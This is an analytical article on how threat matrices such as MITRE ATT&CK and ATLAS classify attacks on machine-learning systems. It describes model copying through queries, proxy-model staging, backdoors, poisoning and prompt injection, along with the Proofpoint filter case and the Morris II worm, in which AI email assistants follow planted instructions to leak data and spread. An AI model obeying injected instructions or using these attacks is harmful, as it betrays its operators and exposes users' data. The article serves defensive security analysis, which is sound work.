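# Attack stages against machine-learning systems that enterprise threat matrices do not cover

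## Threat matrices, attack stages and learned components

A threat matrix is a table of what computer intruders do. Each column names a goal an intruder may have during an attack, and the cells beneath it list ways of reaching that goal. Security teams use these tables to describe break-ins in a common vocabulary, plan tests of their defences and find activity they would miss. The best known is ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, has published since 2015. ATT&CK was developed from attacks on ordinary office computers and networks. Companies now also run systems that contain machine-learning models, and attackers can target the models themselves. Only some of what they do there fits the existing columns well, and security researchers disagree about how much of it is new.

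### How ATT&CK describes an intrusion

An ordinary theft of files might begin when an employee opens a document attached to an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. The document starts a hidden program. Over the next few days, the intruder collects passwords, reaches a file server and copies the company's contracts.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of such an action and a technique as the "how". For the email, the tactic is Initial Access, which MITRE describes as trying to get into the network, and the technique is Phishing. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, in this case Spearphishing Attachment, a targeted email with a malicious file. A procedure is the particular way a real attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) lists more than a hundred procedures for Spearphishing Attachment, including the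 Office documents that the group Sandworm Team emailed to its victims in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply.

The rest of the theft sorts in the same way:

| What the intruder does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the false invoice | Initial Access | Phishing |
| Gets the employee to open it, so that code runs | Execution | User Execution |
| Sets the code to start again later | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job |
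| Copies passwords from the computer | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping |
| Looks for accounts worth using | Discovery | Account Discovery |
| Logs in to the file server | Lateral Movement | Remote Services |
| Packs up the contracts | Collection | Archive Collected Data |
| Sends the package out | Exfiltration | Automated Exfiltration |

The tactics in the columns of the ATT&CK matrix have no fixed order, although the table looks like a timeline. An intrusion may skip several tactics or return to one. The older Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, instead follows a fixed sequence of phases.

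An action's purpose determines its column. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its design, gives the example of deleting files. An intruder who deletes files to cover tracks is hiding, while one who deletes them to do damage belongs under Impact, the tactic for disrupting or destroying systems and data. A technique can also be tagged with several tactics. A scheduled task, for instance, may both maintain an intruder's access and give the intruder higher permissions.

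### What MITRE admits to the matrix

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to spot them. MITRE judged the exercises by how well the defenders detected documented behaviour. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the Enterprise matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). This matrix covers company computers, networks and cloud services. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate matrices.

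The rule of admission follows from that origin. ATT&CK records what attackers have done, mostly as public incident reports describe it. Strom and colleagues grade the evidence, from publicly reported use, through use that only private sources report and use that probably happens but goes unreported, down to published attack research with no known use at all. The curators may admit this last grade at their discretion, if a method looks useful and likely to spread. They do so because attackers have a record of picking up what red teams publish. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to test it.)

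The ATT&CK matrix therefore lags behind research by design. An attack on a model may have no entry because nobody has reported an attacker using it, in which case the missing entry is not evidence about whether the attack works. MITRE does not present ATT&CK as an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, and it does not expect any organisation to cover every technique.

How finely the curators divide techniques also matters. Strom and colleagues give two examples. The curators made process injection, which means running hostile code inside a harmless program that is already running, a separate technique because many groups use it and its core behaviour differs enough from related methods. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly built web form, is extremely common, but the curators added it as a detail to an existing entry, Exploit Public-Facing Application.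 They saw it as one variety of breaking in through a flaw in public-facing software, and defenders do not detect or prevent its many forms in fundamentally different ways.

Columns change, though more slowly than cells, because attackers' goals change more slowly than their methods. MITRE separated Collection from Exfiltration because attackers gather data and remove it at different times, and the two steps give defenders different chances to notice. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that Defense Evasion was also split, into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the security tools).

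MITRE keeps a companion matrix, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. It dates from 2020 and has the same structure as ATT&CK. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics, and all but two of them, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, include a reference to an ATT&CK tactic. ATLAS has a lower standard for inclusion than ATT&CK. It accepts "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups as well as observed attacks (MITRE, 2023), and it grades the maturity of its entries as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Strom and colleagues foresaw roughly this for fields with few reported attackers, where a matrix built by ATT&CK's methods would have to rely on theory and red-team work and would not count as ATT&CK. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a change to monthly releases, compared with two a year for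 ATT&CK, and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project with industry. Cunningham and Dotter argue for a separate matrix because traditional security models remain essential but "do not fully capture" the attack paths that AI introduces.

### What makes a learned component different

A spam filter of the old kind might contain a line of code that rejects any message with a certain phrase in it. If the filter throws away good mail, a programmer can find the line and change it. A learned filter has no such line. The programmer writes a general function f(x; θ), in which x is the message and θ is a long list of numbers, the parameters. A training program then adjusts θ to make the errors on n example messages as small as it can:

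θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Each xᵢ is an example message, yᵢ is the right answer for it, and the loss measures how far the function's output is from yᵢ. A good filter and a bad one may use the same code to compute f and differ only in θ, whose individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own.

The formula also shows what an attacker can manipulate. Someone who controls x can search for inputs that the function gets wrong. Someone who controls some of the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) can change the θ that training produces, and someone with access to the stored model can overwrite θ directly. None of these attacks needs a programming mistake, so there may be nothing to patch. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute these openings to the "statistical,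 data-based nature" of machine learning. They count them as additions to the threats that all software faces, which still apply because a learned component runs on a computer with passwords, ports and ordinary bugs.

Five terms cover most of what follows from this.

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model produce a wrong output. The usual illustration is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The attack does not change the model's parameters.

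*Poisoning* means corrupting the data that a model learns from. If a spam filter learns from users' reports, a spammer with many accounts can report junk as wanted mail and wait for the next round of training. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks at the training stage. Other researchers also use it for planting false documents in a collection that a trained model searches before it answers.

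A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears. An image classifier with a backdoor might label every picture correctly except those with a small white square, which all get the label the attacker chose. Tests on normal pictures will probably miss the backdoor, because those pictures rarely contain the square. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoning or by changing the parameters directly.

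*Prompt injection* works on language models, which receive their operator's instructions and any outside material as one run of text. For example, an assistant summarising hotel reviews might read one that tells it to praise a certain hotel. If the assistant follows that instruction, the reviewer has carried out a prompt injection. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in content the model was reading, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types it.

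An AI agent is a program that takes actions by itself towards a goal someone has set. *Agent memory* is text that the agent stores and reads again in later sessions. For example, an agent that handles invoices might store a supplier's bank details and use them again next month, whether or not they are correct.

The vocabulary is still unsettled, especially for agents. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which it describes as focused on attacks on agentic systems (NIST, 2026). The comment period runs until 18 December.

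### Attacking AI and using it

The attacker may have used a chatbot to write the false invoice, but the table above stays the same because the targets are still an employee, a computer and a file server. Attacks that use AI are different from attacks on AI, though they are often confused in headlines.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on attackers' use of AI. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and maps the account holders' actions to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 observations fit existing categories, and together they covered all 14 of that version's tactics. Most of the help came early in an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used the model to develop capabilities such as malware, and only 54 used it to move through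 a victim's network. The study included only accounts with enough recorded detail to map, which makes the complete fit weaker evidence. Still, the result is consistent with AI mostly helping attackers use familiar methods against familiar targets.

Guru and colleagues report that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that chains the steps of an intrusion together and decides for itself what to do next. Their most dangerous case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a profile much like that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because the agent carried out the work. This gap concerns how the attacker operates and has no bearing on whether the matrix covers attacks on learned components.

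Version 20 of ATT&CK covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI, and MITRE mentions "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" together. The campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure is an example of the first kind, and the techniques for prompt injection are examples of the second. Counting the entries that mention AI would therefore be a poor measure of how well the matrix covers attacks on models.

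Some cases are borderline. A thief who copies a model file from a server takes an AI company's most valuable asset, but uses the same method as the thief who took the contracts. An intruder who plants text that makes a company's own agent fetch the contracts both attacks AI and uses it. This case can be classed as an attack on AI because the intruder had to steer the learned component before using it as a tool. The method is also attractive to intruders because, as MITRE notes in ATLAS, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

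### Three meanings of "no counterpart"

The claim that an attack on a model has no counterpart in ATT&CK can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence: ATT&CK lacks the tactic, it lacks the technique, or a defence failed.

A threat matrix is missing a tactic when none of its columns covers the attacker's goal. Until 2019, the columns of ATT&CK covered intruders who wanted to steal information, but not those who wanted to wipe disks or lock files for ransom. MITRE added the Impact tactic to cover them. According to Strom and colleagues, a new tactic requires a goal, either new or previously overlooked, that fits no existing category. To show that a tactic is missing for attacks on models, one must therefore identify such a goal, not just an unfamiliar method.

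A technique is missing when the matrix has a column for the attacker's goal but no cell in it describes the method. Someone who plants a backdoor to keep influence over a system has a goal that sounds like Persistence, which MITRE defines as trying to maintain a foothold. We would still need to check whether any technique listed there describes doing this through a model's parameters. The curators considered SQL injection covered even though it had no cell of its own, so searching the matrix for the attack's name will not settle the question.

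A matrix also has a gap when it covers an attack's goal and method but the detection or clean-up that normally goes with the entry does not work. For malicious attachments, MITRE advises defenders to link a chain of traces: an incoming email, a file saved to disk, an unusual process, then traffic leaving the network. An email carrying an injected instruction to an assistant that reads the inbox arrives by the same route and may serve the same goal, but it need not leave a file on disk or start an unusual process. Antivirus software has no attachment to quarantine, and training employees to recognise suspicious mail helps little if the assistant reads the message first.

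Under MITRE's rules, a failed defence can be a reason to add a technique to the matrix. When the curators decide whether a behaviour deserves a separate entry, they ask whether it needs different detection or mitigation from its neighbours. Proof that the usual tools miss a poisoned model is therefore an argument for a new technique, or cell. Differences in detection can also support a new tactic, or column, as they did when MITRE separated Collection from Exfiltration, but those two steps also had distinct motives. Without a distinct goal, the same proof leaves open whether the matrix needs a new column.

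## The view that learned systems need stages of their own

A new column in a threat matrix needs a new attacker goal, and the case for separate stages rests on two such goals. An attacker needs access to the model, either to send it inputs or to look inside it, which ATLAS calls AI Model Access. The attacker may also want to fit the attack to that particular model before using it, which ATLAS calls AI Attack Staging. MITRE's earlier threat matrix, the predecessor of ATLAS, had neither column and put much of the same activity under headings borrowed from ATT&CK.

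### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix in October 2020, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. They wrote it for security analysts and used the format of ATT&CK, which analysts already knew. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), reports that 25 of 28 businesses surveyed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see attacks on these systems as a future problem.

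The matrix had seven columns: Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Evasion, Exfiltration and Impact. MITRE's *advmlthreatmatrix initial release*, the accompanying text, explains that "persistence", for example, means persistence in the machine-learning subsystem, whereas in ATT&CK it would mean persistence in the corporate network. Orange cells held techniques specific to machine learning, and white cells held techniques taken from ATT&CK.

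The evasion column differed most from its ATT&CK counterpart, Defense Evasion, which then meant hiding from the people and tools that might stop an intrusion. A draft from 16 October, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), still used the ATT&CK heading, but the released text shortened it to Evasion. The Next Web (2020), describing the matrix that November, called the column "model evasion", which is also MITRE's name in the release for the attack itself. The column held attacks that make a working model give a wrong answer. It also held the poisoning of models and their training data, which an attacker might do long before anyone sends the model a deceptive input.

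The matrix spread model copying over several columns. MITRE put building a rough copy of someone else's model under Reconnaissance, and stealing a faithful copy under both Reconnaissance and Exfiltration. But Microsoft had found in its own work that "model stealing is not the end goal of the attacker" and that it leads to evasion. An analyst following one such attack through the matrix would have filed the copying under Reconnaissance and the search for weaknesses in the copy under evasion, before the attacker had evaded anything.

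ATLAS replaced the matrix in June 2021. Its first version had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of the tactics came from version 9 of ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The ATLAS data file dates the other two, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, to 13 May 2021. ATLAS replaced the matrix's column for evading models with a technique for making a model err, which can appear under any tactic it serves. It also brought back Defense Evasion as a tactic for avoiding detection.

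The project's later front page, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, justifies going beyond ATT&CK by tracing the weaknesses to "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms", much as NIST explains attacks on models. This is a good reason to add techniques, but it does not identify a new attacker goal, so the argument for new columns depends on what the two tactics contain.

Most of the growth in ATLAS since 2021 has been in its techniques. By September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the training company CyberDefenders, puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. The tactics changed more slowly. The first version used ATT&CK's tactics unchanged, and MITRE later wrote its own versions for AI systems. Going by the dates in the data file, it wrote ten in January 2022, Privilege Escalation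 and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025.

As of the July 2026 file, MITRE had not added a third stage without an ATT&CK counterpart. Agents brought many new techniques, but in recent case studies MITRE places them under stages that ATT&CK also has. It files data that an injected instruction gathers through a company's assistant under Collection, and data that leaves through an AI service's web requests under Exfiltration. The view that learned systems need their own stages therefore still depends on the same two stages as in 2021.

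### Gaining access to a model

In ATT&CK, Initial Access means getting into a network, but an attacker can often reach a model without doing that. For example, a customer of an online translation service can use a valid account to send it ten thousand sentences without ever entering the company's network, and every answer reveals something about the model. If the customer is preparing an attack, they may need no further contact with the company to carry it out.

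MITRE defines AI Model Access as an attempt to gain "some level of access" to a model. It lists four techniques, which differ in what they let the attacker do and learn.

| Form of access | What the attacker can do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Send chosen inputs and read the outputs | The model's answers, often with scores, and from them its categories and general type |
| Product that contains the model | Use the product as any customer would | Whatever reaches the user, and sometimes details in logs or metadata |
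| Physical scene | Change what a camera or other sensor records | Little beyond the system's visible reactions |
| Full possession | Run and inspect the model privately | Its design, its parameters and its full list of categories |

A query interface lets other programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. An interface that returns a score reveals more than one that returns only a label. If a spam filter answers only "spam" or "not spam", an attacker who changes one word usually sees no difference. If it returns a score, the same change may move the score from 0.93 to 0.91, which shows the attacker whether the change helped. For this reason, the 2020 release mentioned giving such scores fewer digits as a possible defence against model stealing, although MITRE did not yet prescribe any defence.

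Attackers also use query access more than once during an attack. MITRE lists it as a way to gather information, prepare the attack and deliver the finished input. Its entry also notes that many companies build their products on the same few large models, because training one is so expensive. An attacker can therefore look for a weakness through the model maker's interface and then use it against a different company's product, a risk that matters more now than it did in 2020. The second company has no record of the search, because none of it took place on its systems.

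Attackers can also reach a model less directly, through a product that uses it. In one of MITRE's recent case studies, researchers reached the model behind Lena, Lenovo's customer-service assistant, through the public chat window. Such products may expose more than their designers intended, since details of the model or its outputs can end up in logs and metadata.

Physical access requires no connection to the target system. Someone who alters a road sign affects the input of every passing car without an account, a password or any message to the car maker's computers. The attacker learns very little except how the cars behave, and so has a reason to work out the attack beforehand on another model.

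An attacker can gain full possession of a model through ordinary theft, or from a product that stores the model on the customer's own device. Researchers at the security company Skyld extracted several models from the Android version of Google Photos, including those for detecting faces and objects. MITRE records their work as Discovery, Collection and Exfiltration, followed by AI Model Access, and adds that the recovered files could make an attack on the models possible.

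The new column adds least in the Google Photos case, because ATT&CK already describes how people find, gather and remove files, and "access to the model" there just means having the file. The column adds more when nobody has broken in. A paying customer, a user of a chat window and a person holding a printed sign have all gained something they need for an attack without entering a network. The level of access also limits what the attacker can do next. CyberDefenders goes further and calls the two ATLAS stages a blind spot for any threat model built around hosts and networks.

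The view that learned systems need their own stages is too strong for some cases. Storm-2139, a group that sold illicit access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, got in with customers' exposed credentials. MITRE files using those credentials under Initial Access and sending prompts through the same accounts under AI Model Access. A conventional threat model would cover the stolen accounts, and with a hosted model, logging in and reaching the model are nearly the same event. The separate column records what the login gave access to, which is useful but a weaker reason for a new stage.

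### Preparing an attack on a stand-in

AI Attack Staging covers the work of tailoring an attack to a model. MITRE's definition includes three kinds: training proxy models, poisoning the target model, and crafting adversarial data to feed to it. Attackers usually combine the first and third, using the proxy model to craft the adversarial data. A later section discusses the questions poisoning raises about persistence.

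An attacker can get a proxy by training one on data that resembles the target's. MITRE's red team did this in 2020 when it attacked a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account to find out which identities the model covered, built a proxy from open data, designed a visual pattern against the proxy, and then submitted the pattern through the service's interface. An attacker can also train a proxy on the target's outputs, as the researchers in the Proofpoint case did, or download a ready-made model that does a similar job. Getting a proxy was even easier for Microsoft's red team when it tested a new product for running AI on local devices, because a version of the product's model was publicly available.

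Querying a remote model gives the attacker its answer to one input at a time. An attacker who holds a proxy model also has its parameters, and can use them to calculate, for every part of an input at once, how much a small change would push the answer towards an error. MITRE calls this white-box optimisation. Training uses the same calculation, but to adjust the parameters instead of the input.

The result fits the proxy, and the attacker needs it to work on the target. Whether it does depends on how similar the two models are in one particular respect. Let f be the target and g the proxy, and let x be an input that both handle correctly. Write ∇f for the list of numbers that gives the rate at which the target's loss rises as each part of x changes, and ∇g for the corresponding list for the proxy. The attacker knows only ∇g, and so makes a change of small size ε in the direction of ∇g. To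 a first approximation, this raises the target's loss by

ε × |∇f| × cos α

where |∇f| is the overall sensitivity of the target at x, and α is the angle between the two directions. If the angle is zero, the attack works as well as if the attacker had stolen the target itself. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. An attacker can make up for a poor match with a larger change, but larger changes are easier to notice.

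Two separately trained models often behave fairly similarly because they learned the same task from similar examples. Spam filters at two companies, for instance, will both have trained on a lot of legitimate office mail, and both will probably treat its typical vocabulary as a sign that a message is wanted. A message that uses that vocabulary can get past either filter, even if their parameters are very different. Using several proxies helps because a change that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

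An attack may still fail to transfer. The formula holds only for small changes, and words cannot change by small amounts the way pixels can. MITRE says that an attack "should generalize" if the proxies are close enough to the target, but that inputs optimised on the target itself remain the most effective.

Because transfer is uncertain, attackers have reason to test their attacks first. ATLAS calls this technique Verify Attack. The attacker checks the result on an offline copy of the model or with very few queries to the real one, and can then save the attack until they want to use it. The attack may also work on many devices, because a manufacturer often installs the same model on thousands of them. For a physical attack, the attacker can check the design digitally before printing anything.

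The attacker does all of the offline work on their own computers, so the victim has no login, connection or file to examine. Most attempts to find a deceptive input fail, and on the live system each failure would give the defenders a chance to notice. An offline copy lets the attacker work "without the fear of tripwires", as the 2020 release puts it, and the first input to reach the victim may be one that works. MITRE accordingly warns in its definition of the tactic that offline techniques are difficult to mitigate.

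In a test of an internal Azure service, Microsoft's red team used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. It then searched offline for adversarial examples and replayed them through an exposed interface, disrupting the service as intended. An analyst using ATT&CK could have recorded the use of the account and the calls to the interface, but the two might have seemed unrelated because the work that connected them left no trace on Microsoft's systems. With AI Attack Staging, the analyst has a name for that work and a reason to ask, after a model is stolen, what the thief might be preparing.

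### The Proofpoint email filter

The clearest published example of staging is an attack on Proofpoint's email filter. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security showed that they could get malicious emails past the filter by first building a copy of it. The case was in the 2020 matrix and remains in ATLAS.

Proofpoint's system scored each email by combining scores for its individual words, and labelled the email as spam if the total was too low. It also wrote its scores into the email's headers, the technical lines that most people never open.

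Pearce and Landers collected these scores and used them, together with the emails, to train a copycat filter. They then searched the copy algorithmically for what would earn a good score, and applied what they learned to write malicious emails that the real system rated favourably.

The case sorts differently in the two matrices. The table follows the definitions that each gives for its columns.

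| What the researchers did | Column in the 2020 matrix | Tactic in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the filter's scores from email headers | Reconnaissance | AI Model Access |
| Trained a copy of the filter on those scores | Reconnaissance | AI Attack Staging |
| Searched the copy for what earns a good score | Evasion | AI Attack Staging |
| Got malicious emails past the live filter | Evasion | Defense Evasion |

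ATLAS divides the attack more usefully than the 2020 matrix. It puts training the copy and searching it for weaknesses together in its staging column, which covers exactly the part of the attack that the defender could not see. The researchers did both steps on their own machines and for the same purpose. The 2020 matrix separates them and groups the search with the final emails, although Proofpoint could have observed only the emails.

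The researchers had no query interface to the filter, but the scores in the email headers gave them indirect access that was nearly as good. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. Although the weakness was in a learned component, part of the problem was ordinary, since a program had disclosed more than it needed to. Removing the scores from the headers would have made the filter harder to copy, but would not have changed which emails it got wrong.

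The case is limited evidence for a separate stage. Pearce and Landers were researchers demonstrating a weakness, so it shows that an attack can take this form but not how often criminals use it. A spammer may need less effort to send many variants and see which arrive.

### Copying a model through its query interface

The method that Pearce and Landers used works on any model that answers questions. The attacker sends inputs x₁ to xₙ, records the target's answers, and trains a new model g with parameters φ to give the same ones:

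φ* = the φ that minimises (1/n) Σ loss( g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ) )

This is the training formula from the previous section, except that the attacker replaces the correct answer yᵢ for each example, which is often expensive for an honest developer to obtain, with the target's output f(xᵢ; θ). The target's parameters θ never leave the owner's server. The attacker gets a model that behaves similarly but has different parameters and possibly a different design.

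How closely a copy must match the target depends on its purpose. A proxy only has to resemble the target on the kind of input the attacker intends to send, so a crude copy may be enough. Someone who wants to sell the copy, or to stop paying for the original, needs it to perform well across the full range of inputs. In 2020 MITRE used this difference to distinguish replication, which produces a lower-fidelity copy, from extraction, which produces one that matches the original.

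ATLAS now has two entries for querying a model and training a copy of it, and MITRE describes the querying and training in almost identical words in both. Train Proxy via Replication covers doing this to stage an attack, while Extract AI Model covers doing it to steal intellectual property and belongs with Exfiltration. The split follows ATT&CK's rule of sorting actions by purpose, but it is awkward for defenders because the two look the same while the queries are coming in.

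The largest known cases are of the second kind. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training models on the answers of its model Claude, a practice called distillation. According to MITRE's case study in ATLAS, the companies sent more than 16 million queries through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and focused on the abilities that set Claude apart, such as writing code, using tools and acting as an agent.

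Those figures come to fewer than 700 queries per account on average, which many legitimate customers would exceed. Resellers make the pattern harder still to spot. MITRE describes commercial proxy services that sell on access to AI models and spread the traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, so that the copier's queries arrive mixed with other people's. (A proxy service of this type relays traffic and has nothing to do with a proxy model.)

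Distillation supports ATLAS's AI Model Access stage much better than its AI Attack Staging stage. The companies needed a large volume of answers from a service that remained fully under its owner's control, and AI Model Access describes that well. But MITRE's sequence for the case runs from Resource Development through AI Model Access to Exfiltration and Impact, with no step under AI Attack Staging, because the companies wanted the copy itself. The case shows that copying by query is practical on a very large scale, and the same method can produce a proxy, but it is not an example of anyone using a copy to prepare an attack on the original.

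### Whether ATT&CK already covers preparation

ATT&CK has two columns for what attackers do before an intrusion. Reconnaissance covers gathering information to plan future operations, and Resource Development covers making, buying or stealing what those operations will need. Malware authors also prepare where their victims can't see them, testing their programs against antivirus products on their own machines before release. On this argument, querying a model is reconnaissance, training a proxy is resource development, and a third column for preparation is unnecessary.

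People on the other side of the debate have lent this objection some support. MITRE put model replication under Reconnaissance in 2020. *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021), a set of security conference slides, lists training models for transfer and collecting adversarial examples under "Capability Development", a heading close to ATT&CK's Resource Development. Pearce was one of the two people who copied the Proofpoint filter.

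The best reply is that staging may depend on the target's own outputs. A malware author can buy a copy of Windows to test a program on, but nobody can buy a bank's private fraud model, so the model's outputs may be the only source of information about its errors. In the copying formula, the target's outputs f(xᵢ; θ) are the training data, so this kind of proxy can't be built without them. An attacker with query access may also work in a loop, crafting an input on the proxy, trying it on the target, and using the result to improve the proxy before the next attempt. Under the objector's scheme, each turn of this loop would pass from Reconnaissance to Resource Development and back, and neither heading would show that the attacker was fitting an attack to a particular model.

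The reply is persuasive, but it applies to only some of the techniques in the column. MITRE also counts training a proxy model on public data, or downloading a ready-made one, as staging, and neither uses the target's answers. Both are hard to distinguish from ordinary tool development. Ordinary attackers also sometimes probe a system and adapt an exploit to what they find, so dependence on the target is partly a matter of degree.

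It also conflicts with the argument from invisibility. Preparation that the victim cannot see makes no use of the victim's model, so it resembles any other private preparation by an attacker. Preparation that uses the target's answers is more distinctive, but it leaves queries in the target's logs. The Proofpoint attack combined the two, first collecting scores and then working privately. A defender who adopts the staging column because preparation is invisible will conclude that little can be done about it. If the reason is instead that attackers use the model's answers, the defender will start looking at query patterns, where a customer might stand out by sending inputs that systematically cover the model's range or by resubmitting the same message with tiny changes.

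MITRE classifies attacks less consistently than either argument requires. ATLAS restricts its technique for crafting adversarial data to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score. When attackers tailor text to a language model, MITRE puts the work under Resource Development. In one case study, researchers wrote instructions specifically to get past the classifier that Microsoft uses to catch prompt injection in its Copilot assistant. MITRE does not list this work under AI Attack Staging, even though the researchers fitted it to a known target. It does list the abusive images that Storm-2139's customers generated under that tactic, although those images were the product of the attack and did not help prepare one against a model.

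If the reply to the objection is right, the boundary between staging and Resource Development should depend on whether the attacker uses the target's answers. Refining prompts against a live assistant would then count as staging, as would training a copy on a model's outputs. Downloading a ready-made proxy would move to Resource Development.

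## The view that existing stages are enough

On this view, ATT&CK needs new techniques to cover attacks on machine-learning systems, but no new tactics. Tactics are the matrix's columns, and each stands for an attacker's goal. People who attack learned components use new methods, but they still want to get in, stay in, take things and cause damage. For example, an intruder who tricks a company's AI assistant into sending out its contracts wants the same thing as one who copies them from a file server, so both thefts would belong in the same columns.

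MITRE has fitted new technology into existing stages before. Rees's study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, which reproduces Version 20, lists Execution techniques for containers, cloud administration tools and serverless platforms. These were rare in company networks when MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013, but an attacker who uses them is still trying to run code. MITRE also reuses ATT&CK's goals in ATLAS, where the description of Initial Access differs only in its target, which is "the AI system" instead of the network.

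### Prompt injection in Versions 19 and 20

The AI techniques that MITRE added with Version 19, in April 2026, mostly concern attackers' use of AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes them. Query Public AI Services covers asking a chatbot to research a target's staff, technology or business partners. Generate Content covers making lures, fake job advertisements and cloned voices, with or without AI. Prompt injection appears only as an example, in an entry on invisible text characters, which can hide instructions for an AI system in an email that looks harmless.

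Six months later, Version 20 added two techniques for prompt injection, Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). Rees shows both under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. In ATLAS, MITRE says attackers use prompt injection to generate harmful content, gain a foothold on the system or target the model's user. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a report on a Japanese security news site, says Version 20 also covers taking information out through AI agents.

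MITRE counted 15 Enterprise tactics in Version 19, and Version 20 has the same number, so the curators put all of these additions under existing tactics. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the people who decide when ATT&CK needs a new tactic looked at prompt injection and did not create one. However, they gave prompt injection two cells in the matrix, whereas they had folded SQL injection into a broader entry. This suggests they thought defenders have to handle prompt injection differently from other flaws in public-facing software.

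The decision has little bearing on attacks that work by other means. None of the 22 Persistence techniques that Rees lists refers to a model's parameters, its training data or an agent's memory, and Version 20 added no technique or sub-technique to that column. The nearest existing entries are Compromise Host Software Binary, for altering an installed program, and Implant Internal Image, for hiding code in the templates a company uses to start new servers. A curator could classify a backdoored model file under either. Corrupted training examples fit less well because the attacker never touches the finished model file.

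ATT&CK has a similar gap around access to a model, since none of its 12 Reconnaissance techniques names sending test inputs to a victim's model. Query Public AI Services, despite its name, is about using AI to research a victim. Someone who holds that existing stages are enough can answer that ATT&CK lacks a technique here but not a tactic, because probing a model still gathers information for a later attack.

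### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in describing attacks on language models with familiar stages. Its co-authors include Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and Ben Nassi, who has worked on several of the attacks it discusses. The paper defines promptware as a prompt that behaves like malware. The prompt may be text, an image or audio, and it gets a language model to misuse the permissions and functions of the application around it. An ordinary software flaw, such as a memory error, is not promptware, even in an application that contains a language model.

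They think the usual comparison with SQL injection understates the danger of prompt injection. SQL injection mostly affects a database, but prompt injection can trigger any action the application can take, which may include sending email, opening a connected window, moving money or running code.

Their kill chain has seven stages, which they apply to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The totals below come from their table of cases. The table also gives the ATT&CK tactic closest in purpose to each stage.

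| Stage | What it means for a language-model application | Closest ATT&CK tactic | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's prompt enters the text or other material that the model reads | Initial Access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its operator's instructions rule out | Privilege Escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt uses the model to find out what files, tools and functions the application has | Discovery | 1 |
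| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Command and Control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Lateral Movement | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data, a payment or running code | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact or Execution | 36 |

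Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated on AI email assistants in March 2024, went through five of these stages. A malicious email reached an assistant and used role-play to get around the model's restrictions. The email stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again. The assistant then copied the instructions into outgoing messages, which carried them to other people's assistants. The infected assistants leaked data and sent spam. An analyst who knew only ATT&CK could follow this account without learning a new stage.

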